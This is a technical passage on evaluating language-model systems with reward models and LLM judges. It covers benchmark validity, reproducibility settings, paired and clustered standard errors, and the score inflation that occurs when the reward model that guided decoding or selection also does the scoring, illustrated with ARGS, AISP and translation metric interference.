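Frick and colleagues also tested which of their measures predicts how well a reward model works in training. They used nine reward models to choose training pairs for the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and collected 12,190 human votes on the resulting systems. Agreement with individual votes was the best predictor. Rank correlation had almost no predictive value, and the Skywork model that had ranked systems so well produced a system that people rated no higher than the original Llama. A reward model's score in its weakest categories was a better predictor than its average score. Nine reward models are too few to settle these questions, but it makes sense that agreement with individual votes predicted better than rank correlation, because training depends on telling apart several responses from one system, where a scorer's random errors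 do more harm than when it ranks systems.

Later work suggests that benchmark accuracy predicts some uses much better than others. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven standard benchmarks. RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. When the team trained systems by reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, low benchmark scores predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 worked about equally well, unless the reward model and the system came from different base models or the training prompts differed.

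Generative reward models write out an analysis before giving a verdict, and the reasoning may matter more than the verdict. *R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.37 between verdict accuracy and RLHF results on one benchmark, where most models scored between 73% and 76%. A stricter score that also checked the model's reasoning correlated at 0.95. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark built for personal preferences, predicted the order of reward models better than two older benchmarks did, but its rank correlations were still only 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for reinforcement learning.

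### Why accuracy may not carry over

The most detailed study of this problem is by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect versions of it. This let them measure exactly how much an optimised system lost by following the wrong reward model:

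share of possible gain = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

J is the average reward under the true standard, π₀ is the original system, π is the system optimised for the imperfect model, and π* is the system optimised for the true standard. If π₀, π and π* average 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, the share is 0.5. Wen and colleagues call the shortfall "policy regret".

More accurate reward models tended to produce better systems. The rank correlation between accuracy and the share of possible gain was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. Calibration error was almost uncorrelated with the share of possible gain, at 0.17 and 0.06 for the same two methods.

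If a reward model's errors were pure noise, its accuracy would be enough to judge it by. For example, if the true rewards and the errors followed independent normal distributions, half of any gain in the measured reward would be real for any reward model with 75% accuracy. Wen and colleagues found cases that departed from this pattern. Two reward models can make the same number of mistakes, but one may make them on responses that a system rarely gives and the other on responses that optimisation makes common. Where the errors fall also matters for a scorer, because the average reward depends on its errors on the responses being compared, while a benchmark measures its errors on responses from other sources.

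The kind of prompt matters too. For best-of-N on mathematics prompts, the outcome had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics pairs but only 0.24 with accuracy on coding pairs. The reward models that Frick and colleagues tested also varied in accuracy by kind of prompt. InternLM2-7B-Reward, for example, preferred the correct answer in 73% of mathematics pairs but only 44% of coding pairs, which is worse than guessing.

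The way a response is written also affects its score. RM-Bench pairs right and wrong answers in several styles, and in its hard pairs the wrong answer is presented more elaborately. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), one version of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 88.9% on the easy pairs and 42.1% on the hard ones. An evaluator comparing systems that differ in style needs to test the reward model directly for this bias.

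A benchmark score can also be too high because the reward model has learned the benchmark. Zhilin Wang's *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025) tested for this with 154 questions from the benchmark JudgeBench, whose prompts tell the system to repeat its answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters, which have no bearing on whether an answer is right. Four of five Skywork reward models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points of accuracy. The fifth, which had the most training data and the highest original score, lost 13.6 points and fell behind one of the others. This suggests overfitting to the format, though it doesn't prove that the benchmark was in the training data. An evaluator can run a similar check by rewording a sample of prompts.

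The best protection is a small test set made from the evaluator's own prompts and responses like those being compared. If the systems are strong, it should include pairs in which both responses are good. Wen and colleagues found that five responses per prompt instead of two made the test slightly more predictive.

### Scalar models, generative models and LLM judges

A scalar reward model is the natural choice for average reward because it gives every response a number on a fine scale. Many generative reward models only compare two responses, so they produce no score to average. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) had to run a double-elimination tournament among the responses to turn such comparisons into scores. In an evaluation, it is simpler to compare each system with a fixed reference and report a win rate. An LLM judge can grade single responses, but usually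 on a coarse scale. OpenRS gets finer distinctions by grading each criterion on five levels from −2 to 2 and taking a weighted average.

A scalar reward model scores on such a fine scale that it almost always gives different scores to equally good responses. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" will almost always score differently, though neither is a better answer. These arbitrary differences have little effect on average reward if they are unrelated to which system wrote the response, but they inflate the count of wins and losses. A judge can record a tie if its instructions allow it.

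A scalar model needs far less compute than a reasoning model used as a judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a scalar model computes its score in a single pass through the network. Zhilin Wang compares this to generating one token, while a reasoning judge may generate thousands. Pairwise comparison requires still more compute. Ten systems need ten scalar scores per prompt, but comparing every pair takes 45 judgments. Comparing nine systems with the tenth takes only nine, and Jia and colleagues use this kind of shortcut in training.

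Scalar scores are also easier to reproduce. A judge's verdict can change with the order of the responses or from one run to the next, so *VERA* averages over four orders and *Beyond Rubrics* over three runs. The verdict also depends on how the instructions are worded. In Frick and colleagues' experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rank correlation with people was 0.97 with one published prompt and 0.85 with another. A commercial provider may also withdraw the judge model, whereas anyone can keep a copy of an open reward model.

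Judges and generative models can also give reasons, but the verdict may not be based on them. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a generative reward model with a reward for correct final verdicts. Its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 74.9% on final verdicts but fell from 58.6% to 54.3% on individual criteria. The reasons are useful for finding mistakes, but a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

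For a large comparison on ordinary prompts, a scalar model that has passed the earlier checks is usually the best main scorer. A judge is better when the quality being measured is easy to describe but no reward model has learned it, or when a task such as mathematics requires working through the answer.

### Naming a second scorer in advance

A scorer is independent if it was not used to build any of the systems and shares as little as possible with the reward models that were. Choosing scorers from different publishers does not guarantee this. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports that a 70-billion-parameter model from INF Tech and an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork share training data. Both also start from Llama 3.1. Related scorers tend to make the same errors, so their agreement adds little evidence. A scalar model trained on human choices and a judge from an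 unrelated developer make a better pair.

The evaluator should name both scorers, and say which is the main one, before seeing any results. Otherwise, the evaluator can too easily keep whichever scorer gives the preferred answer. If two systems were equally good and five scorers each independently favoured one at random, the chance that at least one would favour the evaluator's own system is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Real scorers are neither independent nor random, but the evaluator would still be tempted to choose a favourable one.

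Changing the scorer often has little effect on the scores but still changes the order of the models. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI models respond to physical risks, used GPT-5 as its judge, then rescored five models' responses with two other judges. No score moved by more than 1.5 points, but one of the judges reordered three models on one part of the benchmark, where GPT-5 had scored them within 1.9 points of each other.

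When two scorers disagree about which system is better, the evaluator should report both results and treat the order as unsettled. Averaging the raw rewards would not help, because the scorer with the larger scale would dominate. Splitting the results by type of prompt is more useful, since one scorer may be known to be weak on the type that causes the disagreement. If that doesn't explain it, the evaluator can ask people to judge the responses to a random sample of prompts, and read the responses on which the scorers differ most to find out why.

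## Running the comparison and stating its uncertainty

Once the evaluator has named the scorers, the comparison takes seven steps:

1. Fix the prompts, and set aside a separate group for any tuning.
2. Fix each system's decoding settings, and one cap on response length for all of them.
3. Draw one or more responses per prompt from each system, and save the text.
4. Put every prompt and response into the scorer's own template.
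5. Score all the responses with the same software, hardware and settings.
6. For each prompt, subtract system B's score from system A's. If there are several responses per prompt, average each system's scores first.
7. Average the differences over the prompts and attach an interval.

Wang, Lin and colleagues followed much of this procedure when they tested ARGS. They ran every method on the same 1,000 test prompts with greedy decoding, and tuned the settings on other prompts. Their version of ARGS averaged 3.33 and the next-best method 3.24, but they published the averages without intervals, so a reader can't tell whether ARGS would still lead on a new set of prompts.

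A low length cap can put a wordy system at a disadvantage, because it cuts long answers off mid-sentence and unfinished answers may score lower. The evaluator should record how many of each system's responses reach the cap.

### Settings that change the scores

A scorer can give the same text different scores. *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, from the newsletter Interconnects, describes a user who ran one reward model three times on the same preference dataset, changing only the batch size, which is the number of texts the network processes at once. The model agreed with the dataset's labels on 42.9% of the pairs at batch size 1, 47.6% at 2 and 48.0% at 3.

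These figures are rates of agreement, and the average rewards hardly changed. When the tool's developers ran a similar test on 985 pairs, agreement rose from 0.431 at batch size 1 to 0.477 at batch size 5, but the mean reward of the preferred responses was 2.637 both times. Agreement depends on which response scores higher, so a tiny numerical change can reverse the order of a close pair. Interconnects suggests that the problem is worst for models whose mean scores for preferred and rejected responses are close, and here they were only 0.09 apart. For a stronger reward model with a mean gap of 2.6, agreement stayed between 0.764 and 0.776.

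The template had a much larger effect on the averages. The user had chosen the wrong one, and correcting it raised the mean for preferred responses from about 2.68 to 3.61 and the mean for rejected responses from about 2.77 to 3.77. Scoring one system with each template would therefore add a spurious gap of about 0.9 between them. Using the wrong template for both systems is less harmful but still distorts the comparison, since the gap between preferred and rejected responses also changed, from 0.09 to 0.16.

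Truncation and padding can make the software read the reward from the wrong position. With one public model, the developers found that truncation cut off the end of long texts, including the end marker where the software reads the reward. Padding is filler added to shorter texts in a batch to match the length of the longest, and the software can treat it as the end marker. The developers got steadier scores by turning truncation off and putting the padding on the left. With truncation off, the evaluator must ensure that every prompt and response fits within the scorer's length limit.

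A quick way to catch some of these faults is to put five copies of one response in a batch and compare their scores. A correctly implemented model gave all five copies −1.1133, while a faulty one gave them scores from −1.98 to −2.74.

Smaller differences come from rounding. In half precision, a 16-bit number format common in these networks, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, so adding 1 to 2,048 twice leaves 2,048, while adding the two 1s first gives 2,050. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that changing the batch size changes how the processor splits up its sums, and so the order of the additions. Software that keeps the order fixed removes this variation, and running the scorer in 32-bit precision reduces it.

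Rounding also affects the systems that write the responses. Under greedy decoding, a rounding error can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, and the rest of the response may then differ. According to a post by Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), online models vary mainly because the batch size on a shared server changes with the number of people using it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a small set of competition problems had a standard deviation of up to 5.8 points across hardware and batch settings. Scoring one saved set of responses is therefore safer than generating them again for each scorer.

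### The standard error of a paired difference

Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two systems' scores on prompt i, and dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ. The estimated gap is the mean of the dᵢ. If the prompts are independent draws from a larger population, the variance of that mean is the variance of a single difference divided by n, the number of prompts. The variance of a difference depends on the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, s_A and s_B, and on their correlation ρ:

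Var(d) = s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B

SE = √( Var(d) / n )

Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, both standard deviations are 3, and the correlation is 0.7. Then Var(d) = 9 + 9 − 12.6 = 5.4, and the standard error is √0.0054, or about 0.073. An unpaired analysis treats the two sets of scores as unrelated and leaves out the last term, which gives √0.018, or about 0.134. If the measured gap is 0.2, the 95% intervals (the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) are:

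| Analysis | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paired | 0.073 | 0.06 to 0.34 |
| Unpaired | 0.134 | −0.06 to 0.46 |

Only the paired analysis shows a clear lead for A. An unpaired analysis would need about 3,300 prompts per system to be as precise.

Pairing helps because both systems score high on some prompts and low on others. Part of this shared variation is the arbitrary constant that a reward model can add to the scores of all responses to a prompt, and subtracting one system's score from the other's removes it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the paired standard error and the correlation along with the gap, because readers can't work them out from two averages.

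By this formula, the lead of 3.33 over 3.24 on 1,000 prompts is reliable, meaning larger than 1.96 standard errors, only if the per-prompt differences have a standard deviation below about 1.45. If each method's scores had a standard deviation of 3, the correlation between the two methods' scores would have to be at least 0.88. Two variants of one decoding method could be that closely correlated, but the published averages aren't enough to determine whether they are.

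These intervals cover only sampling error. Suppose people see no difference between the systems, but the scorer adds 0.3 to the scores of A's responses because of their style. With 100,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.007 and the interval narrows around 0.3, although the correct difference is 0. Correcting such a bias requires human labels.

A null test can show whether the procedure works as intended. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes one in its design, comparing two separate samples from the same model as if they came from different models. The interval should contain zero about 95% of the time. If it often doesn't, either the standard error is too small or the two samples were processed differently.

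### More prompts or more responses

The differences vary for two reasons. A's expected advantage over B changes from prompt to prompt, and the variance of this advantage is the between-prompt part, ω². A system that samples at random also gives a different response each time, which adds within-prompt variances σ_A² and σ_B². With K responses per prompt from each system, Miller shows that

SE² = ( ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K ) / n

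More prompts reduce all three terms, while more responses per prompt reduce only the last two. Suppose that the variance of 5.4 in the example consists of three equal parts of 1.8:

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Responses per system | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.073 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 0.052 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.052 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.037 |

Doubling the number of prompts here reduces the standard error as much as quadrupling the responses per prompt. If each system generates M responses in total, with K per prompt, then n = M/K and SE² = (Kω² + σ_A² + σ_B²)/M, which is smallest when K is 1. For a fixed number of responses, it is therefore better to use a new prompt for each one, provided that suitable prompts are easy to find. Extra responses per prompt are useful when the prompt set is small and can't grow, but with 1,000 prompts they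 can't bring the standard error below 0.042.

Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both parts for many pairs of language models on tests that marked each answer right or wrong, and found that the within-prompt part was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with unpaired analysis and one response per problem, two models typically had to differ by 11 points for a significant result. Either pairing or averaging over many responses reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4. Reward scores may behave differently because they are continuous. An evaluator can check this with a pilot of perhaps 100 prompts and five responses to each.

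Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, can reduce the within-prompt variance. Miller advises against it because it changes the system under test and may only move the variance elsewhere. The right temperature is the one at which people will use the system. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At the normal temperature, the between-prompt variance is 1/12 and the within-prompt variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so the within-prompt variance disappears but the between-prompt variance rises to 1/4, the same total as before. Extra responses to each prompt can't reduce any of this 1/4, though they could have reduced the original 1/6.

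Some evaluators run the whole test several times on the same prompts and report how much the average varies. This variation measures only the within-prompt part of the uncertainty. A system with perfectly repeatable greedy decoding would appear to have no uncertainty, although a new set of prompts would give a different average.

A study needs about 7.85 × Var(d)/δ² prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ at the usual 5% significance level. In the example, that is about 1,060 prompts for a gap of 0.2 and about 4,240 for a gap of 0.1.

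### Related prompts and repeated tries

The formulas so far assume independent prompts, but many prompt sets contain paraphrases, translations or several turns of one conversation. In that case, the evaluator treats each group of related prompts as a cluster. To get the standard error of the mean difference d̄, the evaluator adds up the deviations dᵢ − d̄ within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by n.

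Suppose the 1,000 prompts are 250 questions in four wordings each, and the differences for two wordings of one question have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error rises from 0.073 to 0.116, and a gap of 0.2 is no longer clearly different from zero. In real data, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on a reading test with many questions about each passage, and almost twice as large on a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages. Several responses to one prompt also form a cluster, so 1,000 prompts with four responses each are not 4,000 independent observations. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates paired and clustered intervals and corrects for multiple comparisons.

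Tuning can also inflate a method's score, because the setting that scores best out of many is partly lucky. Wang, Lin and colleagues tried 15 combinations of two settings for their method, using 300 validation prompts for ARGS. With the variance in our example, the standard error on 300 prompts is 0.134. If all 15 combinations were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would look better than it really was by about 1.74 standard errors, or 0.23. The real inflation would be smaller, since similar settings produce similar responses. Scoring the winner on fresh prompts, as they did, removes this inflation. The baseline should also get as much tuning as the new method.

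Testing 15 systems against a baseline raises the chance of a false positive, even if the evaluator uses fresh prompts and reports every result. If there are no real differences and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 15 tests, a gap has to exceed 2.94 standard errors instead of 1.96. The gap of 0.2 in the paired example is 2.72 standard errors, so it would no longer count as significant.

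### Combining scorers

An evaluator who wants one overall figure from two scorers has to put their scores on a common scale first. Malik and colleagues used ranks when they compared how different reward models scored eight language models. For each of 977 prompts they ranked the eight responses by each reward model's scores, and then averaged the ranks. Other options are min-max scaling, which sets the lowest score for a prompt to 0 and the highest to 1, and standardising, which subtracts the prompt's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. Here is how they treat four responses to one prompt:

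| Response | Raw score | Rank | Min-max | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 4 | 0 | −0.64 |
| B | 1.2 | 3 | 0.025 | −0.58 |
| C | 1.4 | 2 | 0.05 | −0.52 |
| D | 9.0 | 1 | 1 | 1.73 |

Ranks discard the size of D's lead. The other two methods keep it but push the scores of A, B and C close together. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity to extreme scores made min-max scaling unreliable in their experiments. All three methods also exaggerate trivial differences. If the raw scores were 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03, the ranks would be the same, and min-max scaling would put the best response one point above the worst.

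It is usually better to divide all of a scorer's paired differences by their standard deviation over the whole prompt set, so that prompts with large gaps still count for more than prompts with small ones. The evaluator can then average the results across scorers for each prompt and calculate the standard error as before.

A figure that combines several scorers can hide serious disagreement between them, so each scorer's own result should appear beside it. Wang, Lin and colleagues had three reward models rank ten responses from one language model to each of 300 prompts. UltraRM disagreed with one Skywork model on 31% of response pairs and chose the same best response on 36% of prompts. It disagreed with another Skywork model on 40% of pairs and chose the same best response on only 20% of prompts. Random guessing would produce the same choice on 10% of prompts.

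### What to report beside the mean

A mean gap of 0.2 could come from a lead of 0.2 on every prompt, or from a lead of 4 on 5% of prompts and no difference on the rest. A histogram of the paired differences distinguishes these cases, as do the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles.

When bad answers are harmful, the lower tail of the scores is worth reporting separately, for example as how often each system scores well below a fixed reference response to the same prompt.

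The same table should include the mean and median number of tokens per response for each system, and the share of responses that reached the cap. If A leads by 0.2 and its responses are 40% longer, the scorer may be rewarding length, and the evaluator needs to test for that before concluding that A's answers are better.

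## Scoring a system with the reward model that guided it

A reward model's errors bias the average reward most when the same model guided the system, because training or selection then favours responses that the model overrates. Testing on new prompts doesn't remove this bias, since the system favours overrated responses there as well.

### How ARGS earned its average reward

ARGS (Khanov et al., ICLR 2024) is a simple example. In the main experiments, it added 1.5 times the reward to the language model's score for each candidate token. Suppose the language model gives "lights" 12.0 and "lamps" 11.6, and the rewards are 2.0 and 2.4. The totals are 12.0 + 1.5 × 2.0 = 15.0 and 11.6 + 1.5 × 2.4 = 15.2, so ARGS writes "lamps" where greedy decoding would have written "lights". It repeats this for up to 128 tokens.

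Khanov and colleagues then scored the finished responses with the same reward model that had guided the choice of every token. They had also used it to choose a weight of 1.5 and ten candidates, the settings that gave the highest average reward on validation prompts.

ARGS had an average reward of 6.87 and greedy decoding 5.73, a gain the paper reports as 19.56%. The difference of 1.14 is good evidence that ARGS raises this reward model's score, which was not guaranteed because the model was trained on complete responses and ARGS applies it to partial ones. But the gain doesn't show how much better people would find the responses.

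For that, the paper has a separate check. GPT-4 rated pairs of responses to 300 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10, and ARGS won or tied against greedy decoding on 64.33% of them. Greedy decoding therefore won on 107 prompts, and ARGS won more often than it lost only if there were fewer than 86 ties. The published rate pools wins and ties, so it supports a modest advantage at most. Khanov and colleagues ran the same check against three other ordinary decoding methods:

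| Ordinary method | Its average reward | ARGS's lead | ARGS won or tied under GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.73 | 1.14 | 64.3 |
| Top-k sampling | 5.48 | 1.40 | 54.3 |
| Contrastive search | 5.25 | 1.63 | 62.0 |
| Nucleus sampling | 5.12 | 1.76 | 55.3 |

Greedy decoding comes closest to ARGS under the guiding reward model, and nucleus sampling is furthest behind. When GPT-4 is the judge, ARGS has its highest rate against greedy decoding and a much lower one against nucleus sampling. Each rate has a standard error of almost 3 points, and the share of ties may differ between rows, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, the size of the lead in reward predicted GPT-4's verdicts poorly. One possible reason is that greedy decoding repeats itself. In one of the paper's examples, the greedy response asks three times how many strings of lights the user wants to connect.

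Another comparison in the paper is less fair. On prompts from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset of Reddit questions and answers, ARGS averaged 5.98, PPO 5.88 and DPO 5.65. The reward model that scored all three had also guided ARGS and provided the training reward for PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. DPO trains directly on preference pairs without a reward model, so it was the only one of the three that had not optimised this score, which may explain some of its deficit.

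### How much selection inflates the score

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that the guide's score for a response is the response's true quality plus an error. Also assume that, across one system's responses to a prompt, quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

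The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The guiding score has a standard deviation of 1.41, so best-of-16 raises it by an average of 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Quality and error vary equally, so on average quality rises by about 1.25 and the other 1.25 is error.

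A held-out scorer plays no part in the selection. If its errors are independent of the guide's, they average zero over the selected responses, and the scorer reports the correct gain of 1.25. If its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the guide's, it repeats half of the guide's error and reports 1.25 + 0.62, or about 1.87. For any correlation ρ, it reports 1.25 × (1 + ρ).

This can reverse a ranking. Let system A use best-of-16, and let system B be a better language model whose ordinary responses have a mean quality of 1.50 on the same scale:

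| Measure | System A (best-of-16) | System B (no selection) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.25 | 1.50 | B |
| Guiding reward model | 2.50 | 1.50 | A |
| Held-out scorer, errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.87 | 1.50 | A |
| Held-out scorer, independent errors | 1.25 | 1.50 | B |

If both systems use the same guide, part of the inflation cancels. Best-of-4 raises the guiding score by about 1.46 and quality by 0.73, so best-of-16 leads it by 1.04 on the guiding score and by 0.52 in quality. The guiding score ranks the two systems correctly but doubles the lead. The inflation also depends on how accurate the guide is. A program that checks a word limit makes no errors, so selecting responses with it doesn't inflate the score.

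Equal variances of quality and error correspond to an accuracy of 75%. The ARGS reward model's accuracy is close to this, at 74.58%, although noise in the annotators' choices also lowers its measured accuracy. The calculation doesn't justify halving the ARGS result, because ARGS steers individual tokens and real errors may not be normally distributed or independent of quality.

### The practice in 2025 and 2026

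Recent papers on decoding still report average reward under the model that guided the decoding, though usually alongside another measure. These papers are only examples, so they can't show how common the practice is.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (ICML 2026) guide the system with a reshaped version of a public reward model and report the average reward under the original. In their theory, they assume that the original is the user's own utility, which would make its average the right thing to report. In their experiments, however, the original is a learned model with errors, and reshaping its scores doesn't remove those errors.

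They also had GPT-4 compare responses to 300 prompts, partly to check for this problem. With a Llama model on HH-RLHF prompts, the average reward was 2.04 for their version of ARGS, 1.87 for the original, and 0.37 for a version that standardised the rewards. Their version led the other two by 0.17 and 1.67, but GPT-4 judged it better than or equal to each of them on the same share of prompts, 59.3%. The GPT-4 results support the direction of the gains but not their relative size. The paper also includes a test in which one reward model guides decoding and another scores the result.

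Quamar and colleagues define expected reward with the same function that chooses each block of text, but they also report win rates against the unguided system, as judged by GPT-4.1. Their results for the language model DeepSeek-7B show that a guiding score can hide differences between methods as well as exaggerate them. In the task of writing positive film reviews, best-of-30 averaged 0.97 and their method 0.99, both close to the top of the scale, but the win rates were 77.6% and 88.7%. On mathematics, both methods averaged 0.31, but the win rate was 29.3% for best-of-30 and 42.1% for their method.

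Other papers leave the guiding reward model's score out of their main results. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes the best of four responses, repeatedly rewrites the end of it, and uses a reward model to decide whether to keep each revision. The paper reports results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an LLM judge compares responses with those of a fixed system, and on tasks with right answers. One small Qwen model's AlpacaEval score rose from 8.8 to 44.5, and another Qwen model's average on the tasks with right answers rose from 0.398 to 0.557.

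### Metric interference in translation

The most careful measurements of this problem come from machine translation. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it metric interference and define it as using the same or a related metric both to build a system and to evaluate it. Interference is direct when a system uses the metric to choose among outputs at test time, as in best-of-N. It is indirect when the metric affects the system's weights, either as a filter on the training data or as the training target. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to do more harm.

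To study the indirect form, they trained four copies of a small language model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 translation examples each, from a pool of 10 million. They picked one set at random and each of the other three with a different learned metric that rates translations without a human reference. They scored the models' English-to-Chinese translations with the same three metrics and with chrF, which counts character sequences shared with a human reference. MetricX estimates errors, so a lower score is better.

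| Training data chosen by | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 | 24.4 |
| CometKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 | 26.6 |
| xCOMET | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 | 26.1 |
| MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 | 24.0 |

Each learned metric gave its best score to the model whose training data it had selected. The metrics mostly rank filtering above a random draw, but they differ on which filter is best. This pattern did not hold from English to German, where all three gave their best score to the CometKiwi-filtered model, so a large enough difference in quality can outweigh indirect interference.

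For the direct form, Pombal and colleagues used minimum Bayes risk decoding. The system samples several candidate translations of a sentence, and a metric scores each one against the others as if they were human references. The system outputs the candidate with the highest mean score. The idea is that a translation resembling many plausible alternatives is probably a good one. Suppose candidate A scores 0.90 against B and 0.80 against C, for a mean of 0.85. If B and C have means of 0.82 and 0.78, the system outputs A. Best-of-N with a reward model instead scores each candidate on its own.

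They sampled 20 candidates per sentence from a 7-billion-parameter translation model and chose among them either with COMET, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference, or with BLEURT, another learned metric. These are the results from English to Chinese:

| Decoding | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 |
| Chosen by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 |
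| Chosen by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 |

Choosing outputs by COMET score raised that score by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. Ordinarily, when one system leads another by more than one COMET point, people also rank it first more than 90% of the time. That rule doesn't apply here because it comes from systems that had not used COMET to choose their outputs.

The fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because a good paraphrase can share few characters with the reference. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared the two metrics sentence by sentence. As a baseline, they compared a 70-billion-parameter model with the 7-billion one, both with greedy decoding, and found that COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of sentences. When they compared greedy translations with those chosen by COMET, the metrics moved in the same direction on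 about 63% of sentences, while COMET rose and chrF fell on roughly a third. Even where chrF stayed level, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. So a minority of sentences accounts for most of the disagreement between the average scores.

Pombal and colleagues then replaced chrF with human scores, using data from WMT24, the 2024 round of a yearly translation competition, again from English to Chinese. They compared two systems with the same four others, none of which had used COMET. One of the two had used COMET to choose its translations, and the other was GPT-4, which people had rated best on this language pair. For the same advantage in human score, the COMET-guided system showed a larger advantage in COMET than GPT-4 did. The two are different language models, so selection may not explain the whole difference. But the competition's overall results point the same way, since automatic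 metrics ranked the COMET-guided system first in all 11 language pairs and human raters did not.

### What a held-out scorer can and cannot fix

The usual remedy is to choose outputs with one metric and evaluate them with another. Pombal and colleagues tested this by choosing translations with BLEURT and repeating their comparison of COMET and chrF. The COMET scores were again too high for a given change in chrF, though less so than when COMET had chosen the translations. BLEURT and COMET have similar architectures and training data, so they tend to overrate the same translations.

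This also happens with LLM judges. When Prometheus 2, a small model built for grading, chose among Chinese-to-English translations, the mean grade it gave the chosen translations rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while their COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78. An LLM judge is useful as a held-out scorer only if it didn't help choose the responses.

The correlation between two scorers doesn't show whether one is a safe check on the other. COMET and BLEURT had a correlation of 0.75 on the English–Chinese test set. In the model of quality plus error, this fits two scorers whose errors have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, but it fits equally well two more accurate scorers whose errors have variance one third and are independent. In both cases, the held-out score would rise 75% as much as the guiding score. Quality itself would also rise 75% as much if the errors were independent, but only 50% as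 much if they were correlated. Telling these cases apart requires human judgments.

An experiment on decoding shows how much the choice of scorer can matter. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called AISP. AISP adds random noise to the vectors from which a language model computes its next token, then centres the next round of noise on the noise that led to high rewards. After 32 rounds of 32 responses, it outputs the best of the 1,024. The main baseline picks the best of 1,024 responses generated without this search.

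In half of the experiments a reward model called UltraRM guided both methods, and in the other half a reward model called Eurus did. UltraRM computed the final averages in every case, so it was the guide in half of them and a held-out scorer in the rest. Averaging over three language models and two sets of prompts gives:

| Guide | Best-of-1,024 under UltraRM | AISP under UltraRM | AISP's gain | GPT-4: AISP wins minus losses |
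|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | −2.65 | −2.12 | 0.5 | 4.9 points |
| Eurus | −5.04 | −4.85 | 0.2 | 5.2 points |

AISP's gain was less than half as large when UltraRM only scored the responses as when it also guided AISP. GPT-4's verdicts showed no such difference, but with 100 prompts per setting and a standard error of at least 2 points, a small difference could have gone undetected. Eurus may also be harder for AISP to optimise, which would shrink the gain too. With best-of-1,024, responses selected using UltraRM score 2.4 points higher under UltraRM than those selected using Eurus. UltraRM may be the better selector, but its own scores are not evidence of that.

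Eurus is an imperfect check on UltraRM because the teams that built them overlap, and related scorers tend to share errors. For images, an average HPSv3 score is inflated if HPSv3 was also used to pick the pictures from several attempts, and another image scorer trained on similar comparisons may repeat part of the error.

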